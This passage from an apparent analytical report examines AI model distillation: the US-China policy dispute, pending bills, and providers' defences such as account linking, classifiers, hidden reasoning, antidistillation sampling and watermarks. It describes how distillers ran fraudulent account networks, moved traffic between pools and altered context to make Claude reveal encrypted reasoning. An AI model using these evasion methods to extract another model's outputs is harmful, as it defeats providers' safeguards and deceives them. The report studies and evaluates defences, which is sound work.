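China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July, when American officials raised the possibility of sanctions, China had urged Washington to stop politicising technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

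The accusation concerns false identities and forwarded customer data, so the ministry doesn't answer it by saying, correctly, that distillation is common. The ministry also alleges a double standard, claiming that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. This doesn't settle the matter, because DeepSeek permits anyone to distil R1, and an American company needs no false account to do so. Chen and Li's complaint that the agencies provided no evidence is stronger, given the impossible dates.

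When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This fits with DeepSeek's models sometimes calling themselves ChatGPT. The statement is about R1 and doesn't address Anthropic's claims about 2026.

SCSP, the American policy institute, gives the clearest caution about the numbers from outside the companies, although it supports action against distillation. It describes Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified, and notes that they cover different periods and that using a reseller does not prove a customer is distilling anything. SCSP's own total is also imprecise, since its headline gives 44.8 million exchanges for four companies whose minimum figures add up to 45.35 million.

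A count of exchanges shows how much traffic Anthropic linked to a company. Judging whether that traffic improved a student model also requires knowing which replies the company kept, which model it trained on them and how that model would have performed without them. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used its Claude transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it has not published an estimate of their effect. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary work, because Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build their research infrastructure and Anthropic does not say whether its total excludes this use.

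The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who attributed a delay in Zhipu's next flagship model partly to better safeguards against distillation. If that is true, the company was relying on American models' answers enough to affect its schedule. But this is one anonymous account, and Zhipu released another new model, GLM-5.4, during the delay.

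### American measures so far

On 22 April 2026, the House of Representatives' foreign affairs committee advanced a bill, and the next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a White House memorandum, NSTM-4, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Kratsios accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign to distil American models.

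The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the government to assess who is carrying out "model extraction attacks", publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The Lobby's page on the bill, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), records a committee vote of 43 to 0 but no vote by the full House. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass the bill, and also called for Chinese laboratories to be put on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found that no Chinese laboratory had been listed over distillation by October.

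A newer proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing. Pat Harrigan, one of the sponsors, believes that China can follow American companies while spending only 5% to 10% as much. That would be ten to twenty times less, a larger saving than Epoch AI's rough guess for computing power.

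The measure with the most immediate effect is a Commerce Department rule that, since 19 November, has required licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. The rule could also slow distillation, since training on collected answers takes computing power, but it applies whatever the training data is.

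On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report concluding that much of Chinese models' apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American ones. Its recommendations, which are not legally binding, include more sharing of threat information and penalties for illicit extraction. Companies already share some information voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, passes technical details of suspected campaigns to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. The three agencies want companies to compare activity across their services.

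### Consequences for an academic dataset

A university group might want to collect 100,000 conversations from a closed model, publish them and train a small open student model on them, all under its own name and at its own expense. Whether these measures would affect the group depends largely on how lawmakers and providers define extraction.

Under the House bill as introduced, someone can commit a model extraction attack by getting around access controls, using false credentials, or just breaking terms of service that forbid training another model on the answers. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that this definition is too broad and depends too heavily on terms of service. A provider that tightened its terms would in effect widen the scope of a sanctions law.

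The group's nationality would then matter, because the bill applies to "entities of concern", which must be foreign. A foreign group can qualify by being located in China or Russia, or by carrying out a model extraction attack from anywhere outside the United States. A Canadian university that broke Anthropic's terms could therefore qualify, but an American one could not. The UltraChat team worked mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so it would meet the location test. The committee amended the bill after its introduction and may have narrowed these definitions.

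The bill also lets officials infer someone's purpose from the number and pattern of queries, whether the queries concentrate on particular abilities, and when they were sent relative to another model's development. A dataset project would often show all of these signs, since it sends many similar requests shortly before training a student model. The bill excludes training that complies with the terms or has the owner's express permission, so written permission would protect the group from this law as well as from a contract claim.

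The voluntary measures could still harm American researchers. Google's complaint concerned researchers as well as companies, and OpenAI's memo mentioned university laboratories. If providers share lists of suspicious accounts, a group wrongly accused by one provider could lose access to all of them. The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected group might then unknowingly publish a damaged dataset, and models trained on it would be damaged too. NIST's guidance could reduce this risk if it included a way for researchers to identify themselves, though a Chinese university would probably count as an entity of concern under that bill too.

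Chip controls would hardly affect the group directly. Training the first 7-billion-parameter Baize model took nine hours on one processor, far below the scale the new rule targets. Export rules generally don't cover research that anyone can freely obtain, so the group should still be able to publish the dataset even if some companies that download it are later added to the Entity List. Working privately with a listed company would be riskier.

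The group could avoid closed models by using an open teacher with a permissive licence. But many of the best open models are Chinese, and two other proposals would restrict the federal government's use of those. Zhou reports that the China FIREWALL Act, a House bill from October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern" and software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation.

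Neither proposal is law, and neither would stop the group from publishing its dataset, but they could make it less attractive to anyone who sells to the American government. It would also be hard to tell which models the proposals cover. Prabhakar and colleagues used both GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 to produce their customer service conversations, so a company that trained on them would have to decide whether its model was "substantially" derived from DeepSeek's. Using an American open model as the teacher would avoid the question, but on Raschka's December figures the best one, Amazon's Ergo, was almost twice as far behind the closed models as the best Chinese open model.

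## Detecting, deterring and tracing distillation

A provider of closed models can act against distillation when someone opens an account, when a request arrives and when the reply goes out. Once a suspected student model is public, the provider can also search that model's output for traces of the teacher's text. These measures can make distillation more expensive and easier to prove, but they can't make it impossible, because the provider has to show its customers the answers it sells.

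### Linking accounts

If Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling access to Claude, or using it from an unsupported country, it can ask for proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. In February 2026, Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. These were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, but an honest university group would use them too.

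Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against a large reseller. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts, such as related internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, to try to identify the organisation behind them and act against the whole group. Xu Chao (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, that by October Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began.

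Such links can mislead, because a university's students may share an internet address and a department's credit card, and a routing service can send thousands of unrelated customers' requests through a few accounts.

### Patterns across many conversations

Providers also run classifiers to separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones, but a single request often contains little evidence either way. Anthropic published an example that approximates prompts it has seen many times. The prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning", and many honest customers might write something similar. The pattern becomes clear only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

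Conversations with a good user simulator are harder still to recognise. UserLM's messages scored almost as human as real people's on a detector of AI-written text. If such a simulator talks to Claude about skis or a cover letter, the transcript may look no different from a customer's. Prompted simulators are easier to spot because they write long, polite messages, but companies also use them legitimately to test their chatbots.

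Training data for chat also tends to be broad. A project with opening lines as varied as UltraChat's would lack the narrow focus that Anthropic lists as a hallmark of distillation. To detect it, the provider would have to rely mainly on volume and on patterns visible only across many conversations, such as similar structures and synchronised timing.

Request volume alone proves little. Creating an academic dataset of 100,000 four-turn conversations takes 400,000 requests, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Xiaomi, and a company that tests a customer service agent every night could send as many.

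### Why most flagged requests may be innocent

Suppose that one request in 10,000 belongs to a distillation campaign. A classifier catches 90% of these requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. A million requests would then divide as follows:

| Kind of request | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everything else | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

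Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged requests, about 8%, are distillation. The share is low because distillation is rare, not because the classifier is poor. A flag multiplies the odds of distillation by $0.9/0.001 = 900$, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 11.

The provider can do much better by counting flags for each account. Suppose every account sends 1,000 requests, and one account in 500 belongs to a distiller who mixes 50 distillation requests with 950 ordinary ones, so one request in 10,000 is still distillation. An ordinary account gets one false flag on average, while a distiller's account gets about 46 flags. If the classifier's errors are random, an ordinary account has roughly a one-in-nine-million chance of reaching ten flags. A provider that investigated every account with ten or more flags would find nearly all the distillers and hardly anyone else.

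However, errors are unlikely to be random. A company that sends the same unusual template all day may trigger the classifier every time. In the worst case, all the false flags fall on the same 0.1% of ordinary accounts. Among a million accounts, the provider would then suspect 998 innocent customers and the 2,000 distillers, so about a third of its suspects would be innocent. Counting flags also helps less when a campaign spreads its requests over many accounts, unless the provider can link them.

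Anthropic says its two-stage classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The share of the classifier's flags that are correct also depends on how common distillation is and on whether Anthropic judges requests one by one or in groups.

### What Anthropic's October figures measure

Many of Anthropic's newer defences protect Claude's reasoning, which distillers want more than its final answers. The API returns this reasoning in encrypted form, and Claude now also summarises it to make stolen transcripts less useful for training. In an Anthropic test reported by Xu Chao, a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The degree of protection depends on the student's score before training. Summarising removed about two fifths of the gain if the student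 started at 60%, and more than four fifths if it started at 70%.

A customer's program normally sends Claude's encrypted reasoning back with the next message so that Claude can build on it. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. Distillers had often altered this context to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The check applies to all API accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Reasoning from some models can also be reused only by the account that produced it or a linked account.

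On 12 October, Anthropic announced that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this claim is based on "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which was 10 to 100 times lower than before. The figure does not measure how many ordinary answers distillers collected or how good their student models became.

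The estimate is also Anthropic's own, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out. Anthropic calls the evidence early and acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to defeat all the new protections together. It also says it doesn't know how long the results will last.

Estimates of this kind also miss any extraction the provider doesn't recognise. If distillers became better at avoiding notice, the true reduction is smaller than the measured one. Some may have moved to other providers, as Zhipu did when Claude Fable's filters hindered it, which would lower Anthropic's count without slowing the student model's training much. Anthropic makes a similar point when it urges other companies to build their own defences.

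### Costs to honest developers

The check on returned reasoning can break programs that have nothing to do with distillation. Many agents shorten the early part of a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through, and each of these changes can now produce an error. Developers can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but Claude then answers without it and may write significantly more tokens. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common kinds of editing, so developers can do much of the work of adapting in a one-time rewrite.

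Some of it is permanent. The developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, tells developers who remove secrets or personal data from a conversation to remove all the reasoning after the point where the material first appears. A company that deletes a customer's address from a long exchange loses most of Claude's earlier reasoning. But conversations that nobody edits are cheaper to process, because the API can reuse cached text more often, and a leaked transcript no longer exposes the private details in the reasoning.

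If a classifier wrongly blocked one request in 1,000 at random, an agent that sent 50 requests per task would be blocked in nearly 5% of its tasks. Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated attempts at extraction more expensive, but an honest customer may also pay for a request that Claude never answered.

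Blocking distillers loses Anthropic money, since they pay for what they use. Xu Chao reports that the company has turned away traffic amounting to trillions of tokens and given up what it calls meaningful revenue. That is a reason to take its efforts seriously and to expect less effort from a provider that needs the money more.

Researchers have also lost access to Gemini's reasoning traces, which some prominent early research on reasoning had built on. Google at first let users read the traces but quickly hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects.

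### Whether hidden reasoning protects conversation

These defences offer very little protection against distillation through ordinary dialogue. Someone building a dataset like UltraChat adds one message at a time, leaves earlier messages unchanged and stores only the final replies, so preserved thinking would not interfere. The ChatGPT models behind Baize, UltraChat and PlatoLM had no separate reasoning to hide, and student models trained on their replies still learned to converse.

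Visible text can be enough to train a student model, even where reasoning matters most. Hong and colleagues showed this by using GPT-5.2-chat's marking schemes to train a small student in mathematics. Hiding the reasoning probably makes such training slower and more expensive, but a conversational student mainly needs good replies to realistic messages, which the provider sells to everyone. Unless a provider is willing to alter those replies, its main defences against distillation for chat are its checks on accounts and traffic.

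### Text that harms the student

*Antidistillation sampling* alters a model's text so that it stays useful to a reader but a student model learns less from it. Savani and colleagues (2025) introduced the method for reasoning traces in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It shifts the teacher's probabilities towards tokens that would worsen the performance of a student trained on them.

A provider can't know which student its customer will train, so it uses a stand-in, the proxy student. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on a task the provider wants to protect, such as solving maths problems. If the proxy takes a training step of size $\eta$ on the token $v$ after the text $x$, its weights move by $\eta \nabla \log p_\theta(v \mid x)$. Its loss on the task then changes by about $\eta\,\Delta(v)$, where

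$$\Delta(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(v \mid x)$$

If $\Delta(v)$ is positive, learning this token makes the proxy worse at the task. The teacher, whose ordinary probabilities are $q(v \mid x)$, now picks each token with a probability proportional to

$$q(v \mid x)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher generates text normally. Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be very slow, so the method estimates $\Delta$ by shifting the proxy's weights slightly and comparing its probabilities before and after.

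Suppose the teacher would normally choose "so" with probability 0.6 and "then" with probability 0.4, and that $\Delta$ is −1 for "so" and +1 for "then". With $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the two become almost equally likely. A nonsensical token with an initial probability of 0.001 would stay close to that even if its $\Delta$ were also +1. The text therefore remains readable, but many small choices shift towards tokens that are worse for the student to train on.

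The changed word choices also make the teacher's answers worse, because some of the words it would have chosen were better. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the provider accepted a 20% drop in the teacher's. This was a much better trade-off than raising the teacher's temperature to make its text more random. The figures apply to settings in which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems.

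Few customers would pay for a model that had become a fifth less accurate. A provider could use the method only on accounts it suspects, but it would again face all the difficulties of detection. Mistakes would also be worse than with blocked requests, because a wrongly suspected customer can complain about a failed request but may never notice subtly weakened answers.

The protection may not last, either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths on a small Qwen student and found that the defence fails once the student goes through reinforcement learning.

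The method is poorly suited to conversation. A maths problem has a right answer, so the provider has a clear loss to protect, and a customer who only wants that answer may tolerate odd wording in the steps before it. In a chat, the customer reads the whole reply, and no single score defines a good reply.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

A watermark does not stop anyone from training on a model's text, but it can help to show that someone did. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at every step. A fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens is green, and the model slightly favours these. Readers are unlikely to notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. Ordinary text of $N$ tokens should contain about $\gamma N$ of them. If it contains $g$, the statistic

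$$z = \frac{g - \gamma N}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)N}}$$

gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that fine-tuning on watermarked text leaves detectable traces of the watermark in the student, an effect they call radioactivity. The student learns which words tend to follow which, including some combinations that the teacher used more often only because of the watermark key. Its own text then contains slightly more green tokens (those the key favours) than expected by chance, even though its developer never added a watermark.

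Suppose $\gamma = 0.25$ and an investigator collects 10,000 tokens from a suspected student. About 2,500 of them would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 43.3. If 2,700 are green, $z$ is 4.6, and a model not trained on watermarked text would score that high only about once in 500,000 tests. With 1,000 tokens, the same green share (27%) would give a $z$ of only 1.5, which happens by chance about 7% of the time. The formula treats tokens as independent, so the investigator should count a repeated phrase only once.

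Mixing the teacher's text with other training data weakens the signal. If only a tenth of the student's data is watermarked and the excess of green tokens shrinks in proportion, from 2 percentage points to 0.2, the investigator needs 100 times as much text, or a million tokens, to reach the same $z$. That is practical with an open model, which anyone can run. Open weights also allow more sensitive tests, since the investigator can examine the model's predictions as well as its text. Sander and colleagues could detect training on watermarked instructions in an open model with high confidence when as little as 5% of the data was watermarked.

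Paraphrasing weakens the watermark in a different way, by replacing tokens. Because each green list depends on the token before it, changing one word can also spoil the evidence from the next. In reworded passages, the share of green tokens falls back towards $\gamma$. If rewording halves the excess over $\gamma$, the investigator needs four times as much text for equally strong evidence. If another model rewrites every reply in full, little of the teacher's watermark may remain for the student to learn.

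A positive test would show that the student trained on text from the watermarked teacher, but not how its developer obtained that text. The test could be positive for a developer who downloaded a public dataset like UltraChat as well as for a company that used thousands of false accounts. A provider could narrow this down by giving every customer a different key, but it would then have to run many more tests. If it tried the keys of 24,000 accounts on a model that had not trained on watermarked text, it would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one match as strong as the one above.

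The provider also has to watermark its replies before anyone collects them. Sander and colleagues found that detecting training on text without a watermark is difficult in the most realistic situations.

### Recognising a teacher by its habits

If there is no watermark, an investigator can compare the student's style with the suspected teacher's. Gudibande and colleagues' comparisons with ChatGPT showed that copied style is fairly easy to find. What Anthropic calls behavioural fingerprinting is a different method, which detects patterns in customers' requests rather than in finished models.

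But a model can pick up the same habits, including the teacher's name, from web pages and public datasets, as DeepSeek's V3 may have done. If 60% of models deliberately trained on ChatGPT's replies sometimes called themselves ChatGPT, and 30% of models trained only on web pages did too, then seeing a model use the name would only double the odds of deliberate distillation. An investigator who had put the probability at one half should raise it to two thirds, which is far from proof.

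The absence of such habits is even weaker evidence, because developers routinely delete stock phrases and introductions from their data to improve its quality, as Zephyr's developers did.

Unlike outside investigators, a provider may still have the exact replies it sent to the accounts it suspects. If the student model is open, the provider can calculate the probability the student assigns to those replies and compare it with the probability for similar replies that the same teacher wrote but never sent to anyone. A general resemblance to the teacher should raise both equally, so a clearly higher probability for the sent replies would suggest that the student was trained on them. The provider would still have to rule out that the customer had published the replies and the student's developer had found them on the web.
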